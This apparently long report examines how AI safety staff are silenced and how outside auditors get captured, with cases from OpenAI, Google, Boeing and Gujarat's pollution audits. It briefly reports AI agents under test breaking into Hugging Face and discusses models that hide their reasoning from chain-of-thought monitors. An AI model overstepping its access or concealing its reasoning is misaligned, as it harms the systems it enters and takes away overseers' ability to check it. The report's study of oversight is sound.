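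Judging by the published accounts, the India test fell well short of these standards. The joint board hadn't approved it, OpenAI's directors apparently heard of it by chance, and the chatbot's users didn't know they were testing an unreleased model. Still, it was reasonable to want a small trial of a model that posed little danger. Microsoft could have asked the board for an exemption with a limit on users and an end date, and the board might well have agreed if Campbell's view of the risk was right.

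## How are people who raise AI risks pressured into silence?

Someone who understands a danger in an AI system well, wants to raise it and hasn't taken any favours may still say nothing because they expect to suffer for reporting it. Managers don't have to threaten anyone to keep staff quiet if staff have already seen a colleague suffer for speaking up.

### Why silence can be rational

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a dissatisfied employee can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes her slower to leave, which gives voice time to work, but managers listen more carefully if they think she might eventually go. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses its most determined critics. If the most worried researchers at an AI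 company resign one after another, its safety team may become easier to work with even though its systems are no safer.

Critics who stay can also lose their influence. Hirschman drew on James Thomson's account of officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues treated them as resident critics and heard them out politely, but discounted their views because everyone already knew what they would say.

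In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argue that workforces keep quiet about problems many employees can see partly because of managers' fears and beliefs. These managers fear criticism and believe that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They tend to centralise decisions and react badly to complaints. Employees discuss what they have seen and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. After executives reportedly ignored security warnings from two OpenAI employees, a colleague might well decide that speaking up is pointless, even if nobody punished the two employees.

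The 2000 paper is theoretical. In a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample is small, and one such occasion in a career isn't much, but the result suggests that silence about serious matters is common.

Someone who warns about a fault in an AI system puts her own career at risk, while many people share the benefit. Suppose a fault will cost 10,000 customers $1,000 each, or $10 million in all. An engineer thinks a warning has a 20 per cent chance of getting it fixed, so speaking up is worth $2 million to the customers on average. If she is a customer herself, her own share is $200. She also thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the warning will damage her career and cost her $400,000, so speaking up costs her $20,000 on average. If she thinks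 only of herself, she will say nothing, even though the expected benefit to customers is 100 times the expected cost to her.

Most engineers care about other people. This one will speak if she values a stranger's dollar at about one cent of her own, because one per cent of $2 million is $20,000. Suppose the company then dismisses a colleague who raised a similar problem, and she raises her estimate of the risk to her career to 20 per cent. Speaking now costs her $80,000, so she will speak only if she values a stranger's dollar at four cents or more. If she also decides that managers rarely listen, and lowers the chance of a fix to 5 per cent, that threshold rises to sixteen cents. One dismissal can therefore silence everyone who values a stranger's dollar at between one and sixteen cents, without the company punishing any of them.

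A dismissal can discourage colleagues from raising risks even if it wasn't retaliation, because they act on what they infer from it. They will probably infer more if they don't know the exact reason. An employee who hears that someone lost his job for sending a secret design to a competitor can avoid doing that. If she hears only that he talked to outsiders about safety, she may stop talking to outsiders.

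### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training data. That November, a manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had objected and agreed on a better process for future papers, and that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. In early December, Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says that Google fired her. Google also objected to an e-mail she had sent colleagues criticising its record on diversity.

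Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave the company's side in a message to staff. He wrote that the paper was submitted a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. In his account, Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google declined them and respected her decision to leave.

The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on whether an offer to leave later is a resignation, and on why Google objected to the paper. Google's explanation would be more convincing if the company applied its review rules evenly. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. A manager can easily use a rule that staff routinely break to act against one of them, though one colleague's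 experience can't prove that Google did this.

More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter, and the paper, published in March 2021, became far better known than it would otherwise have been. But the Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru.

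### Exit agreements and confidentiality

Leaving a company normally makes it safer for people to criticise it, because it can no longer fire them. Until May 2024, however, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, who revealed this in Vox, reported that the agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who refused to sign with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. The company backed down after the press took up the story.

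Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to do so, though he may not have read them closely. That power could have kept people quiet for years even if OpenAI never used it, and outsiders wouldn't have known because staff had also promised not to discuss it. Altman announced in summer 2024 that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling equity, according to a report reposted by CapEdge.

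Confidentiality agreements are harder to object to, since every technology company has secrets. But employees can hardly warn the public about an unreleased model without describing something confidential. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024) noted that several of the OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals. Anonymous whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reported that senators then asked Altman about agreements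 that might have stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. All three had worked on keeping AI models' reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on keeping it readable, which Wang co-authored.

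*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026, Balesni was campaigning inside OpenAI for companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed his own version with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

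Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt because of an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to conduct a limited inquiry, and Korbak became the main technical contact for it. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal. He also says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access.

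On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, managers called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

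The three fired researchers each report a different explanation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's e-mail inbox. According to Financial Express, she says that the company had given her this access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive e-mail by mistake and told the executive at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

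On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies. They denied leaking to The Information and said they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors in the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion with other safety researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations, because they feared their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed.

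Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni wrote that he thought the company had dismissed all three because they put safety ahead of its short-term commercial interests, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed an employee for doing so. It agreed with the researchers about monitoring and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

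### What outsiders can't establish

Nobody outside OpenAI can check most of this. OpenAI hasn't published what information the researchers supposedly mishandled or which policy they broke, and it didn't accuse them of leaking to The Information in its statement of 9 October. Greenblatt denies being the source. The public doesn't know whether other employees used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, or whether the managers who made the decision had opposed Balesni's campaign.

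Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. All three researchers had expressed alarm in public without losing their jobs, so OpenAI had earlier chances to punish criticism if it wanted to. Korbak had even posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy that he could say so, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by thezvi that is otherwise sceptical of the company. OpenAI may also have legal and ethical reasons not to publish evidence about former employees.

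The lack of a written explanation gives the researchers' account some support, as does the fact that all three had been pushing for more openness with outsiders. OpenAI has faced similar accusations before. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for better whistleblower laws, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Several disputed dismissals are a reason for suspicion, but they don't establish why any one person was dismissed.

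Both sides could also be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that managers would have overlooked in someone who caused them less trouble. The dismissals would then follow OpenAI's policies, but the remaining staff would still learn that criticism is risky.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any.

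Evidence that other staff are afraid to speak comes mainly from the dismissed researchers. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. His claim is plausible, but he isn't neutral, and it would be hard to check with a survey because frightened people don't usually answer them. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't stop talking altogether, since more than two dozen sources described the companies' internal debates to Axios in November. Because they spoke anonymously, their employers' safety committees couldn't easily ask them what they knew.

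### The case for secrecy

OpenAI has good reasons to protect its designs. They may determine who wins an extremely expensive commercial race, and foreign governments presumably want them. The Free Press Journal mentions that a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company was arrested a few weeks before the dismissals.

Keeping a design secret can also make AI safer. If The Information was right about Astra, the leaked technique made models stronger and harder to monitor, and competitors who learned of it might have copied it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the article confused but said he was worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. The dismissed researchers wanted to prevent that race, so leaking the technique would have worked against their own campaign. This makes them less likely to have been the source, but it also helps explain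 why OpenAI would take a leak so seriously.

When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", it told employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures. These exceptions limit what METR can learn, but an Anthropic researcher at least knows in advance what she may say, and doesn't have to guess whether a conversation her manager encouraged will later look disloyal.

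The disappearing messages are harder to judge. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But they also destroy evidence that might have cleared him, and a company investigating a serious incident has reason to want complete records. OpenAI could let an independent lawyer examine its evidence and say whether it justified the dismissals, without revealing any designs. The people who raise risks would still have to trust the lawyer, so it would help if someone outside OpenAI's management had a say in the choice.

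### David Robinson's resignation

Soon after the dismissals, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he had worked there for about three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He had therefore helped produce much of the formal record that outsiders use to judge the company.

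Robinson objected mainly to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this method accepts occasional failures, which will become more serious as models become more capable. He didn't think another policy would solve the problem, because he traced it to the confidence of people who have succeeded by moving quickly. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him calling for two changes. He said AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also said that before companies build much more capable systems, researchers need a science that can show whether models will behave safely when nobody is watching.

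OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had done both that year. There is also a reasonable case for iterative deployment, because some faults appear only when many people use a system, and a company can learn from small failures how to prevent large ones. Robinson's argument is strongest for systems whose first serious failure could be a disaster.

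He didn't claim that anyone had silenced him. He left OpenAI and spoke out in an essay, which would have been much riskier under the agreements that the company used before 2024. But OpenAI lost someone who knew its safety process from the inside, and although he can now criticise the company freely, he no longer sees its test results.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce the personal risk of speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct, and that many of the AI risks that worry employees don't involve any. A company can legally build a model that its own researchers think is dangerous.

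In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. To be protected, a worker must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She can report inside the organisation or go directly to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has an anonymous online channel. If she goes to the press, the directive protects her only in certain cases, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. If she is dismissed after reporting and sues, the court presumes that the dismissal was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had other justified grounds. She isn't liable for disclosing a secret if she reasonably believed that she had to do so to reveal the breach.

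The directive defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of a rule. That could help someone who reports hollow oversight, because a deployer that appoints an overseer and ignores her may be defeating the rule's purpose. But the high-risk duties don't apply yet, so for now there is little to report under them. Developers of general-purpose models already have duties under the Act. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip about a breach of those duties, but she would probably struggle to use a European employment right to challenge an American dismissal.

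California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees of frontier developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update their directors every quarter on the reports it receives. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

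The protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and engineers in other departments who notice a danger. To be protected, an employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or correct the problem. Balesni's discussions with executives might qualify if he described a sufficiently specific danger, but messages to Greenblatt wouldn't, whatever their content.

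Federal protection for AI whistleblowers is still a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

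Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate AI companies, though the form of any legislation is unclear. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

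A worried employee may find it easier to approach an evaluator such as METR than a government, because the evaluator understands the technology and may already be working with her company. California's law doesn't protect that conversation, and neither would Grassley's bill as introduced, so she has to rely on her employer's permission.

OpenAI has since written some rules for such conversations. On 16 November, it announced that staff from METR and three other organisations would work as embedded assessors, so Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to abandon METR hasn't come true. But assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry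 it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules protect secrets and guard against false rumours, but they also mean that an employee who wants to tell Apollo something her managers would rather keep quiet may first have to let OpenAI know that she is talking.

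## Can outside auditors and evaluators be captured?

An outside evaluator doesn't work for the company it checks, so managers there can't dismiss its staff or block their promotion. But the company may choose the evaluator, pay its fees and decide what it gets to see. That dependence can lead to capture, in which the evaluator serves the company's interests instead of the public's.

Payment is the most obvious route to capture. An auditor who reports too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites earlier research in which auditors were laxer when they faced more competition or could sell other services to the firms they checked. An auditor's staff may also not want to annoy a company that could later hire them.

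A company that controls access to its models can influence an evaluator without paying her. It decides which version of a model she tests, for how long, and with which logs. She is captured if she softens this year's report so that the company will let her back in next year. If she only sees very little, she is poorly informed but may still report that honestly.

Auditors may also come to see things as their clients do. They often have the same training and know the same people, so a client's excuse can sound reasonable even to an auditor with nothing to gain from accepting it. Max Bazerman, who studies decision-making, and his colleagues argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is right, changing who pays auditors might not help much, but an experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that it can help a great deal,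 at least as part of a larger reform.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The system had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator certified auditors and could remove them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that failed to file an audit could lose its water and electricity.

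However, plants chose and paid their own auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably skipped some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement, so its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 of the plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

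- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever they reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

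Near the end of the second year, the colleges also carried out back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same plants.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The back-checks found that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. Auditors' readings clustered between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

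| Particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor paid very little could save money by making up a reading just under the limit instead of taking one, so the bunching of readings there probably reflects skipped work as well as hidden pollution.

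Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reporting by about 80 per cent, though the gap between 39 and 14 per cent in the table suggests that some continued.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't be the only reason for the improvement. The result also suggests that sympathy with clients wasn't the main problem in Gujarat, because the same firms reported more truthfully when their income didn't depend on pleasing the plants' managers.

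About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raised that group's average. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

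Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme pollution. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants that later filed audits. Honest audits probably wouldn't have reduced pollution if the regulator had never punished anyone.

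Every plant under the new system received the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. A higher fee without back-checks would leave auditors free to take both the fee and a bribe. With back-checks alone, plants could still prefer auditors known for leniency. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

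Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But that timing wasn't random, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump.

Applying the 80 per cent figure to AI would be a mistake, because a second laboratory can check an audit by measuring dust from the same chimney, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a chatbot is safe. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, and a permanent system would need a levy or public funding. The experiment is still unusually good evidence that a mandatory audit by a certified outsider can be almost useless when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor.

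### What makes factory auditors strict?

Big brands hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. Short and colleagues analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out in 66 countries. Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. They reported 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit, and these differences amount to about 0.6 and 0.3 of a violation.

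A team would also report about one more violation if its best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses in how to audit, rather than two. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference. Teams that included women reported 6 or 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams.

This study was observational, and nobody rechecked a sample of the factories to see what the auditors had missed, so a factory with fewer reported violations might simply have been safer. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing audits of the same factory over time and allowing for improvement between audits. They also learned from interviews that brands didn't decide who paid based on a factory's record. The payment effect is therefore unlikely to be due only to worse factories having stricter auditors.

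Eight per cent is small compared with what happened in Gujarat. The auditing company may have been protecting its reputation with the brands, its most important customers, whereas Gujarat's regulator barely used the reports it received. But a small difference between auditors doesn't mean the stricter ones found everything. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

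*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) concludes that audited organisations shouldn't pay their auditors, and that companies should rotate and train auditors. Rotation is the easiest of these changes to adopt, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. A new auditor who also depends on the plant for the fee has much the same reason to be lenient as the last one.

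### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

An auditor can be an employee of the company being audited, which is an even closer tie than a contractor has. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but it lets some employees of manufacturers do part of the checking. Boeing pays these "authorized representatives" at its own plants, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests when they decide whether a design meets the agency's requirements.

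Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Most pilots hadn't known the software existed. Democratic staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

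Investigators found several cases in which Boeing's authorized representatives didn't give the FAA important information. In 2013, one agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which contributed to the crashes. He didn't report these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately.

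Boeing had evidence from an internal survey in November 2016 that its representatives were under pressure. More than 520 people in its certification unit took part, and 39 per cent of the representatives who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80 per cent had experienced it more than once. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for Boeing and the FAA at once. According to a letter by DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the investigation, 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure.

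Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97 per cent of employees in the survey understood the process for reporting such pressure. This is compatible with the other figures, because employees can know where to complain and still be afraid to do it. Boeing's chief engineer said the company trained managers to treat representatives properly, and that the FAA had audited its response to the problem and agreed with it. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020.

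The survey recorded what people perceived, and it doesn't show that pressure caused any particular decision about MCAS. But Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training. Under a 2011 contract, it had to take $1 million off the price of each 737 MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required pilots to have simulator training for the aircraft. Southwest initially ordered 150, so this requirement could have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone.

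In the simplified condition for collusion, the contract increased Δ, the gain from lenient oversight. It did this even though it wasn't a side deal with an overseer, and an airline understandably wants to keep its training costs down. The company that stood to lose the money also paid the representatives' salaries.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification to industry, and 49 per cent didn't believe that safety concerns would be addressed. After the first crash, FAA officials drafted a review that found Boeing had complied with the regulations in its handling of MCAS.

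There is still a serious case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know far more about its aircraft than the FAA could learn from outside, and flying became much safer in the two decades before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating a lot of its work. The committee's report came from one party's staff, and a study of two disasters can't show how often representatives did their job well. But the Boeing case does show that technical knowledge and formal authority to represent the regulator weren't enough, since the representative who raised the right concerns in 2016 raised them with Boeing.

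### How far does the EU rely on outside assessors?

The EU AI Act often avoids the problem of captured auditors by not requiring an outside auditor. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For uses such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, Article 43 requires the provider to do this assessment itself. The provider examines its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

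Some biometric systems are an exception. If the provider hasn't fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent official specifications, a notified body (an organisation approved by a national authority for this work) must assess the system. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedures in existing product law, which often involve a notified body too.

The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public authority carries out the assessment instead. The Act gives notified bodies more protection than Gujarat's auditors had. They must be independent of the provider and can't sell consultancy that would compromise their judgement. They can ask for the relevant data and, if other ways of checking aren't enough, for access to the trained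 model.

A notified body must also tell other notified bodies when it refuses an approval, so a rejected provider can't easily take the same system to a more lenient body. But a provider that expects a refusal can still apply to a lenient body first. The public may see a certificate in the EU's database without seeing the full assessment, so outsiders will struggle to tell which bodies are lenient.

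The largest general-purpose models come under separate rules. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator here as well.

### Audit duties and registers in American states

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's later Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved before a release. It doesn't require an audit, so the developer decides whom to invite and what to show them.

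A state can go further by making audits compulsory, as Illinois has chosen to do, or by keeping a register of auditors. California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. A register could help a regulator identify dishonest auditors and stop companies from hiring them.

Gujarat's old system required audits and certified the auditors, but it still produced false reports. Compulsory audits gave every auditor a supply of customers, but those customers wanted a favourable report at a low price. The power to remove dishonest auditors had little effect while nobody repeated their measurements. An AI audit law could fail in the same way unless it also stops companies from shopping for auditors and pays someone to check the auditors' work. It should also settle who can publish the results, since some employers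 covered by New York City's Local Law 144 paid for a bias audit and then didn't post it.

Copying the Gujarat reform exactly would be difficult. Random assignment works when there are dozens of competent auditors, as there were in Gujarat. If only four organisations can test a frontier model properly, and two of them already advise its developer, only two are left to choose between.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

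In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. No statute required either company to do so. Evaluators working inside a company could see much more than they would by testing a finished model for a week.

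Each company chose its own evaluators. METR is working with both companies, which gives it some independence, because it would still have some access if one of them ended the arrangement. But this also means that two competitors depend on the judgement of the same small nonprofit. If METR has a blind spot, a second opinion from the other company's evaluator may not reveal it, because METR evaluates that company too.

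Payment may put less pressure on METR than on a commercial auditor. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But it still depends on the companies for access, because an organisation that exists to study frontier models has little to study if they exclude it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit outside evaluators' access. Anthropic withholds some technical information from METR, and OpenAI restricts unapproved conversations between its staff and assessors from Apollo Research. OpenAI also limits how Apollo can report what employees say, which gives it some control over publication. By contrast, auditors in Gujarat sent their readings to the regulator whether or not the plant agreed with them.

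People also move between evaluators and AI companies. Mikita Balesni, for example, worked at Apollo before he joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes for a job at an AI company might assess it too leniently. Balesni's case suggests that evaluators can also influence the companies they join, since he went on to campaign inside OpenAI for models that outsiders could monitor.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best recent example of what an invited evaluator can do. Despite its limited access, METR published a detailed report in late August, according to the Associated Press. This was a fairly easy test of independence, though, because the attack was already public and refusing an inquiry would have made OpenAI look worse. A finding that nobody outside the company suspected would be a harder test. And if employees think Tomek Korbak lost his job for how he dealt with METR,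 they may tell its evaluators less next time, even if nobody pressures the evaluators themselves.

### Do evaluators need the company's goodwill?

AI companies can fairly reply that evaluators can't see anything without their cooperation. The models run on the companies' computers, and an outsider may need weeks of help from engineers to understand the logs. If evaluators treat everyone as a suspect, staff may answer only the questions they have to. A company that faces harsh conditions might also withdraw from a voluntary scheme, and then nobody outside would see its unreleased models.

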